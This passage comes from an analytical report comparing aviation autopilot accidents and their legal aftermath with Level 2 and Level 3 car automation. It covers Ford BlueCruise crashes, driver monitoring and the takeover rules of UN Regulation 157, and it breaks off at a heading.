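The rule for overriding the autopilot made this worse. According to NTSB (1994), a letter to the American aviation regulator, a push of about 33 pounds on the column disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force would disconnect it. The same push could therefore return control to the pilot or lead the autopilot to trim against him. Boeing and Douglas aircraft had disconnection methods that worked at every height, though a designer might want to stop an accidental nudge from disconnecting the autopilot just before touchdown. The NTSB thought that either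 a disconnection method that worked at every height or an alert about the moving stabiliser would probably have prevented the accident.

Before the Nagoya crash, Airbus already knew that pilots could end up pushing against the autopilot. In January 1989, the crew of an A300 approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered a go-around and pushed against the autopilot for ten seconds, and the nose later rose to 35.5 degrees. In June 1993, ten months before Nagoya, Airbus issued a software change that let pilots disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet by pushing on the column. It recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines had not installed it on the aircraft that crashed. Airbus made the change mandatory in December 1994, after an order from the French regulator.

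The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors without weighing them against each other. Several concerned the crew, who engaged the autopilots in the wrong mode, kept pushing the control wheel and coordinated poorly. Others concerned Airbus, whose go-around lever was easy to touch by accident, whose manual was unclear and whose aircraft gave no warning about the trim. The Commission also criticised the French regulator for not promptly ordering the software change. It doubted that better training could solve the whole problem, because people think less well under great stress, and asked for a design review that took this into account. In January 1995 the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents recommended studying how to ensure that the pilot always has priority over the automation, either by disconnecting the automation when the two conflict or by clearly alerting the crew.

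In the civil case, the Nagoya District Court ordered China Airlines in December 2003 to pay about 5 billion yen to relatives and survivors, and dismissed the claims against Airbus. It found that the crew had acted recklessly and that the aircraft's design was not defective. Under international rules, accident investigators look for ways to prevent another accident and do not assign blame or liability, so a design can be worth changing without being legally defective. Still, the airline had to pay for an accident that, according to the NTSB, a different disconnection rule would probably have prevented.

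### Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control

The crew of Air France Flight 447 received control suddenly and with false information. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, and two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* gives 2:10:05 as the time the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One copilot announced that he had the controls.

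The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the stall warning sounded twice. The flight controls also changed from normal to *alternate law*. In normal law, software prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, but in alternate law the only protection against a stall is a warning. The other copilot read this change aloud from a screen within about 20 seconds, but knowing the name of the new law did not help the crew, much as knowing the mode had not helped the crew at Nagoya.

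The crew needed only to hold a steady pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned, less than a minute later. Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, and the aircraft soon stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. BEA, the French investigator, split the flight into phases at the disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning.

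The stall warning became misleading. Its computers rejected their data when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. The aircraft at Nagoya had a similar rule with a 75-knot limit, and its stall warning stopped after two seconds although it was still stalled.

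According to the investigators quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the accident sequence began when inconsistent speed measurements led to the autopilot's disconnection and a change of flight control law. The crew then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The final report also covered the crew's training and the poor communication between the pilots.

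### The French trials

French judges disagreed for years about whether the conduct of Airbus and Air France had caused the deaths in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent both companies to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them of involuntary manslaughter. It found some acts of imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

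The prosecution appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies. It fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. In the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a summary of the faults, the court holds Airbus responsible for four kinds of negligence:

- It did not provide a message that explained the cause of the failure within the first seconds.
- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
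- It classed the failure of the speed probes as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It delayed telling airlines what it knew, and so delayed better training.

Air France had not trained its crews for this situation and had made too little use of reports from its own pilots, who had repeatedly met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each of these faults contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors broke the chain of causation and were the only cause of the crash.

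The two courts disagreed about whether these copilots would have kept the aircraft flying if the companies had informed and trained them better, which nobody can test. The earlier incidents support both sides. Other crews lost their speed readings and landed safely, so the failure was survivable with the training of the time. But those incidents also alerted the companies to a problem that a less fortunate crew might not survive. The appeal court's view is easier to defend for training than for the missing message, since this crew had trouble using the messages it did receive.

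DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". In its own, more cautious summary, the court denies that the pilots' faults were the only cause, so the pilots may still have made mistakes. In *Crash du vol AF447*, the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling because it did not reduce the accident to an isolated human error.

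Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's position at the first trial.

### Asiana 214: the autothrottle stops holding speed

The crew of Asiana Flight 214 relied on a function that had stopped working without any fault in the equipment. Their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, so he selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. The automation started a climb instead, because the selected altitude was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

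That action put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and no longer controls speed. The annunciator displayed the word HOLD, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the system was holding the speed. The crew believed the autothrottle would add power when they needed it. On the 777 it would have done so in some other conditions, even when it was off, but not in HOLD.

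The speed fell for more than a minute, from above the target of 137 knots to little more than 100. A low-airspeed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The crew added power a few seconds later, but by then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

In 2014 the NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed and were late to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, among the contributing factors. This ranking is open to question. Checking the airspeed is among a pilot's most basic duties, the crew had time to do it, and they did not need to understand HOLD to notice that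 the aircraft was slow. But an autothrottle is meant to let pilots give their attention to other things, and this one stopped controlling speed in a way that few pilots would guess. The Bangalore crash, 23 years before this one, also involved idling engines and a crew who had not noticed the change of mode.

### The 737 MAX: software acting during manual flight

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, so pilots would have assumed they were flying by hand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The system used one sensor at a time, and if that sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after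 the pilot released the switch.

In its 1994 letter, the NTSB compared Airbus unfavourably with manufacturers whose aircraft cut off the electric trim when a pilot moved the column against it. The 737 had a switch that did this, but Boeing designed MCAS to bypass it, so pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. Over about six minutes, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without knowing what was moving the stabiliser. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but only after several minutes and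 with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

After the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, Boeing told pilots about MCAS and reminded them to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, MCAS first trimmed the nose down on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 at 05:40:00. The pilots trimmed against it about 12 seconds later and used the switches to cut off the electric trim after about 35 seconds. By then the aircraft was so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed less than four minutes after the first activation. All 157 people on board died.

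Boeing's safety analysis for certifying the aircraft assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. The figure came from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. According to a 2020 US House committee report, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and Boeing had judged that such a delay could be catastrophic.

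The response time Boeing assumed for pilots was less of a problem than the situation to which Boeing applied it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, that failure also set off a vibrating control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to identify the deadly stabiliser movement amid warnings that pointed to other problems, so a test pilot's response time to a single known fault is a poor guide to how long they would need.

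Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, the missing information, faulty maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and the false data it received. The NTSB and the BEA objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. The criticism is fair, but it does not make the four-second assumption sounder. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the column. The last change meets the French recommendation of 1995.

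### Boeing's settlements

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because employees had misled an FAA group about MCAS. The manuals did not mention MCAS, partly because of this deception. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer the prosecution, including $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for crash victims' relatives and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In 2022 a jury acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot of fraud charges over the same events.

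In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to improve its compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and investments, including $444.5 million for the victims' relatives. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 despite his reservations, and relatives appealed.

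In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted in 2021 that the aircraft had been unsafe and that the company was liable for compensation, and it did not blame the pilots. In return, the relatives gave up punitive damages. Most families settled privately. The first jury to decide an amount, in Chicago in November 2025, awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger. No court has had to divide the fault between Boeing and the Ethiopian crew, so the cases offer little guidance on how to divide it.

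### What carries over to cars

A car's driver can face the same problem as the crew at Nagoya, where the same push had opposite effects in different conditions. In the Delft driving simulator, about one newton at the wheel's rim was enough to override the automation. Overriding the A300's autopilot took about 147 newtons at some heights, and at others no force would override it. Either rule might be reasonable, but a person in an emergency has no time to work out which one applies. The state of the vehicle at the switch also matters. When the first officer at Nagoya regained control, the autopilot had already put the aircraft far out of trim, and a driver can regain control of a car that is going too fast or is too close to an obstacle.

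The 737 MAX is also relevant to testing takeovers in cars. A confused person facing several alarms is likely to need more time to respond than a test with one expected fault would show, and car drivers vary more in skill than airline pilots do.

The biggest difference between airline pilots and private motorists is training. An airline is responsible for training its pilots on the manufacturer's aircraft, and the Paris court punished Air France for failing in that role. Motorists have no equivalent organisation, and few receive any training on their car's automation, so the duty to explain it falls mainly on the manufacturer and the seller. Abbink argued that trained crews and ample time make traded control workable in aviation. These accidents do not refute him, because most flights involve many mode changes and end safely, but they show that training alone is weak protection against a badly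 designed switch.

A second pilot does not always catch or correct these problems. At Nagoya the captain identified the mode but did not get the first officer to leave it, and at San Francisco an instructor missed the falling speed. On the day before the Lion Air crash, however, an extra person in the cockpit seems to have prevented an accident. A driver usually has nobody to check the display or take over.

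Height gives pilots time to respond. The crew of Flight 447 had more than four minutes, and even the crew at Nagoya had 100 seconds, compared with two to four seconds in the Xiaomi crash. However, a car can often stop safely at the side of the road, while an aircraft must keep flying. No autopilot on these flights had anything like a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Airliners must carry recorders for both flight data and cockpit sound. French specialists recovered Flight 447's recorders from the ocean floor in 2011, two years after the crash. Without them, nobody could have known that the pilot had kept pulling the nose up. At Nagoya, the sound recording showed that the captain knew which mode was engaged, which the flight data could not have shown. In the Xiaomi crash, by contrast, the police received the vehicle data from the manufacturer, whose own system was under suspicion.

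## Level 2 driving: the system steers and the driver answers for it

A driver supervising a Level 2 system has much the same job as a pilot monitoring an autopilot, but without the training or a second pilot. The system may not warn the driver when it makes a mistake or meets something it cannot handle, so the driver often has to initiate the switch to manual control. In two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB reported on in March 2026, neither driver took over, and the software kept steering until impact.

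### How BlueCruise works

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, as it worked in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. It switches on only if lane markings are visible on both sides, the car is centred between them, and the driver is looking ahead and holding the wheel.

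BlueCruise has two modes. Hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable markings, at up to 113 mph. A sensor checks for the small forces that the driver's hands apply to the wheel, and a message appears if it detects none for 15 seconds. Hands-free mode, which Ford sells by subscription, allows the driver to let go of the wheel, but it works only on certain mapped highways and at up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80, the system automatically switches to hands-required mode, and the driver has to notice a new icon on the instrument panel, much as a pilot has to notice new letters on the annunciator.

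In both modes a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert the driver can feel. Finally the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

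These alerts depend on the driver's eyes, so a driver who faces forward gets none of them, however close an obstacle is. The car has two other functions for obstacles, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which use their own rules.

### Why it is hard to watch a machine that works

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether people can supervise a machine as well as they can operate one. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot maintain effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Stepping in also takes practice and a feel for the current situation, and people lose both when they are not doing the job.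 Bainbridge noted that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

Later research mostly supports her. In a 2022 laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people saw brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A driver supervising a good Level 2 system also rarely encounters a hazard the system cannot handle, and each improvement makes such hazards rarer.

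Several studies on real roads found that drivers use phones and screens more, and look away for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. A field trial published in 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared two systems from the same maker. Drivers did considerably more of this with the later system, which steered for longer without a break. Another 2025 study followed drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel, and found that they got a warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. These studies don't prove that automation causes all of the inattention, since drivers may save other tasks for easy stretches of road, where they also tend to switch the system on. In a survey covering three makers, owners said that doing other things was safer with the system on than off.

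The IIHS found no lower crash rate for Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems than for similar cars that had only crash-avoidance functions such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Some driver inattention might be acceptable if Level 2 systems prevented many crashes.

One Ford driver crashed in the 26th minute after starting the car and the other in the 16th. Neither had been driving for long, so fading vigilance is a weaker explanation for these crashes than drivers' tendency to find something else to do, which the research also describes.

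### San Antonio: a driver the monitor classed as attentive

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. The recorders registered no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver would have had the Honda in view for about 12 seconds. The driver of a car some way ahead of the Mach-E had changed lanes and avoided the Honda.

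The Ford's driver had bought the car new and had driven it almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The camera system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second in total. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset its five-second timer. A driver could look at a screen most of the time without causing an alert. In the laboratory, even people who expected a hazard in half of the scenes needed about 0.25 to 0.45 seconds to detect one reliably, so a 0.2-second look was too short to show that a driver had seen anything.

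The system alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It concluded that he relied too much on the automation, and it found no sign that he was intoxicated. The Honda driver's alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped there.

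### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died, one standing beside the cars and the other getting out. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

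The NTSB estimates that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Cannabis may have worsened the driver's impairment. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment. Congress had ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new cars, but the agency missed the deadline.

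For the last five seconds, the system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had a man of similar height sit in the same position in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone. The system classed him as looking at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits behind the wheel and faces the driver, so it cannot detect an object above the wheel that blocks the view. The test involved only one person in a parked car, but it showed that the fault existed.

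Her speed greatly reduced her chance to respond. Because the road curved, the stopped cars were visible from only about 160 metres away. That gave her at most 5 seconds at her speed, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. A car ahead of her may have blocked part of that view before it swerved, but the recording is too short to show when it moved.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. The NTSB gives the cut-off as 65 mph, and NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a summary of a defect investigation, gives it as 62. Both cars were going faster than either figure. Ford's reason was that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Accepting missed hazards to avoid false alarms is defensible for cruise control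 alone, but harder to defend in a hands-free mode that works at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention the cut-off.

The remaining safeguard was emergency braking, which requires more certainty than a warning because braking by mistake is more dangerous than a false warning. In Philadelphia the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the only reliable protection in these conditions.

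From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking to avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph and at least activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study of American crashes, that lower impact speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

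The investigators also criticised two settings that Ford left to drivers. Drivers could turn off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver in the crashes had done this, so it did not contribute to them. Drivers could also use BlueCruise without the function that adjusted the Mach-E's cruising speed to the posted limit, or use the function and still set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The function must have been off in Philadelphia, because it would have held the car to 65 mph at most. That would still have let the car go through the roadworks hands-free at 20 mph over the limit.

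### What the probable causes include

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". It listed the Honda's position in the lane and the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as contributing factors. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB again found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, this time because of "impairment from alcohol that may have been worsened by cannabis use" and distraction, probably by her phone. It listed her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

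Both statements list the driver first. Only the Philadelphia statement mentions Ford's conduct; the San Antonio statement mentions a limit of the equipment. Neither mentions a regulator or the faults in driver monitoring, although the report criticises both at length. But of the report's six new recommendations, four are for the Department of Transportation and NHTSA, two are for Ford, and none are for drivers. The investigators may think drivers' behaviour caused the crashes but doubt that telling drivers to behave better would prevent more of them.

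As in aviation, the NTSB's finding of probable cause does not establish legal liability. Under its regulations, the NTSB does not investigate "for the purpose of determining the rights or liabilities of any person", and a federal statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits over the accident. A court could clear a party the NTSB names or hold liable a party it leaves out.

Ford stressed that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", in a statement quoted by Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That is compatible with the report, which describes "implementation deficiencies". The equipment largely did what Ford had designed it to do, but the investigators faulted that design. Ford's statement, which CarPro printed more fully, also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". This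 is clearly right for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the impaired driver was the man in the stationary Honda.

NHTSA decides whether the cars have a safety defect in the legal sense. In January 2025 it moved its investigation of an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es to the engineering analysis stage, which can precede a recall. It noted a pattern of owners reporting that cruise control failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles. The owners often described this as unexpected, and some had to brake hard themselves.

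### The Tesla crashes and what came of them

The NTSB had already investigated four crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, another Level 2 system. In May 2016, a Tesla near Williston, Florida, hit the side of a lorry that its sensors had not detected. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to attend to other things. In January 2018, another Tesla ran into a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California.

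Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane and into a barrier while the driver probably had a game open on his phone. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, he had told relatives that the car had made the same error there several times. He knew the system could fail at that spot and relied on it anyway. In March 2019, a Tesla hit another lorry in Delray Beach, Florida.

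In all four fatal crashes in the table, the investigators' probable cause included a driver who was not paying attention because they relied too much on the automation. The table shows that the investigators treated the other parties less consistently. The Mountain View entries come from the NTSB, and the Delray Beach entries come from the agency's statement in Electrek.

| Crash | System or maker | Regulator |
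|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steered out of the lane; Tesla's monitoring of the driver was ineffective | Not named |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Tesla's design let the driver stop paying attention, and Tesla did not limit use to suitable conditions | NHTSA had no method of checking makers' safeguards |
| San Antonio, 2024 | BlueCruise and emergency braking could not detect and respond to the stationary car | Not named |
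| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford did not properly integrate speed control with BlueCruise | Not named |

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using their systems in unsuitable conditions and to find a better way to check attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. By September 2019 Tesla had not replied, Fortune reported. By 2026 the NTSB had rated five makers' responses on monitoring acceptable and one unacceptable. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet sell a Level 2 system, but its BlueCruise has both safeguards, a camera that monitors the driver and a restriction of hands-free driving to mapped highways. Both BlueCruise crashes happened on those highways with the camera working. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million cars to add safeguards, according to CBT News. NHTSA has since been investigating Tesla's newer Full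 Self-Driving system, and in March 2026 the agency widened that investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles, Claims Journal (2026) reports.

Common standards have taken longer. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring and asked NHTSA to make it compulsory. SAE International never replied. NHTSA did some research but has not set a standard, so in 2026 the NTSB replaced the request with a more specific one. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

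### A clear duty, or one that people predictably fail

The case for holding drivers responsible begins with what Ford told them in the Mach-E manual: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The San Antonio driver knew the system well and received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor there or in any of its earlier Level 2 cases. Both drivers could have looked up. Someone driving an ordinary car at 75 mph who looked at a screen for four seconds out of five would clearly be at fault, and it is not obvious why paying for a convenience should reduce that fault. The Philadelphia driver would have been breaking the law even without automation.

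The case against makers is that a company selling a hands-free system to many thousands of people can predict that many of them won't supervise it constantly, even if any one driver can. Researchers had described this problem for decades before BlueCruise went on sale in 2021, and the NTSB had been reporting fatal examples since 2017. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, the test should be what ordinary people manage over months of uneventful driving, and the road studies suggest that many of them don't manage to supervise the system constantly.

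In an ordinary car, a driver who looks down for several seconds risks drifting out of the lane, and most drivers know it. A Level 2 system removes that reason to look up. So although nobody blames the carmaker when people text in ordinary cars, the maker of a Level 2 system should provide an effective substitute, which is the job of the monitoring system. Some evidence also supports having the driver and the system share the steering, which the NTSB cites as a way to keep drivers engaged. Shared steering keeps the car less exactly in the middle of the lane, and drivers who can feel this pay more attention. This supports Abbink's argument for shared control, but shared steering cannot help in a hands-free mode.

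The duty was also less clear than the manual's sentence suggests. Drivers knew they had to watch the road, but Ford had not told them that above a certain speed the cruise control would not respond to a stopped car. A driver who has seen the car slow for traffic hundreds of times has good reason to expect it to do so again. Drivers who knew about the cut-off might have taken the duty more seriously, though the duty itself would have been the same.

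These arguments apply unequally to the two crashes. In Philadelphia, the driver's drinking and speed would be serious faults in any car, and Ford's share of the responsibility is mainly that it let the system run hands-free at 27 mph over the limit. In San Antonio, a sober driver kept looking away from the road in a pattern that Ford's software counted as paying attention. The October 2025 protocol from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test, under which a car should warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver's two alerts imply that he had reached that total about eight seconds before the crash, and in the last five seconds he never looked at the road for as long as half a second.

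Judging a 2022 car by a 2025 protocol would be unfair, and a driver who had carried on after two alerts might have ignored a third. Stricter monitoring also produces more unnecessary alerts, which drivers may learn to disregard. But Ford chose the 0.2-second reset, and before selling the car it could have tested whether a driver can recognise a stopped vehicle in that time.

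## Level 3 driving: the takeover request and the seconds after it

A Level 3 system changes the driver's job from watching the road to being ready to take over when asked. In a Level 3 car, the San Antonio driver could have studied his charging map, and the car would have had to deal with the stopped Honda. Taking over is difficult because someone who may have been reading has a few seconds to start driving when the system reaches its limits.

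### From the request to a standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets exact rules for this handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. United Nations treaty records show that it took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version, used here, allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. The Council of the European Union listed the regulation among those that might change again in June 2026.

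Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second) when it signals the driver to take over, and the driver does nothing. The table assumes the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds, although the rules let it slow down.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The system drives and the person may do something else | 33 m every second |
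| 0 s | A visual signal appears, with a sound, a vibration or both | 0 m |
| 4 s | By now the warning must have become stronger and include something the driver can feel | 133 m |
| 10 s | The minimal risk manoeuvre may begin | 333 m |
| 18.3 s | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 m/s² throughout | 472 m |

The braking distance in the last step is v²/2a, or 33.3² ÷ 8, which is about 139 metres. The system should normally aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². If it braked half as hard, the car would need 611 metres in all. At 60 km/h and 4 m/s², the whole sequence would take about 200 metres.

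### What each stage requires

While driving, the system must obey traffic rules and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must also be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. Ford's BlueCruise could not do this at the speeds of the two fatal crashes.

The driver still has obligations during this stage. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the system must issue a takeover request. It must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it cannot find two, it gives a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system must issue a takeover request.

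With these allowances, a driver who falls asleep just after a successful check might have 30 seconds before the warning, 15 seconds of warning and a takeover request lasting at least 10 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car would cover 1.8 km before it began to stop. That is acceptable if the system can keep driving for that long, but much less so if road conditions are about to exceed its limits.

The timing of a request depends on its cause. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does not respond. In the example, this means at least 472 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must issue the request when it detects the problem. It keeps driving while it waits for a response, and it must shut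 off any film or game on the car's own screens.

The driver may not have ten seconds to take over. If the sensors first detect a barrier 200 metres ahead, a car at 120 km/h will reach it in six seconds. The system therefore cannot rely on the driver to avoid the barrier and has to brake while the takeover request is still active. At 5 m/s², the hardest braking that the regulation does not class as an emergency, the car would stop in 111 metres. A Level 3 system that met this regulation could have warned the driver as late as the system in the Xiaomi crash did, but it would have had to keep control and try to stop.

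If nobody responds, the car switches on its hazard lights and heads for the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk. That may be the hard shoulder, but the regulation also lets the car stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better. After a severe failure, such as brake loss, the car may begin this manoeuvre at once, and the person may not get ten seconds to take over. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart it before using the system again.

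Stopping in the lane is a poor outcome on a fast road. A Level 3 car stopped on a motorway at night would be the kind of obstacle that both Mach-Es hit.

If the driver responds, the system switches off once they are holding the wheel and it has confirmed that they are attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or making a head movement directed towards driving. The car cannot switch automatically to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding the speed, which prevents one kind of mode confusion. The system may reduce its steering support gradually, and functions such as emergency braking stay on.

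The conditions for taking control don't include a minimum time for the driver to work out what is happening on the road. A driver can meet them within two seconds of looking up, before knowing how fast the car is going or whether there is a lorry beside it. National laws determine when responsibility passes, but drivers can't drive well until some time after they take control.

### How long people take

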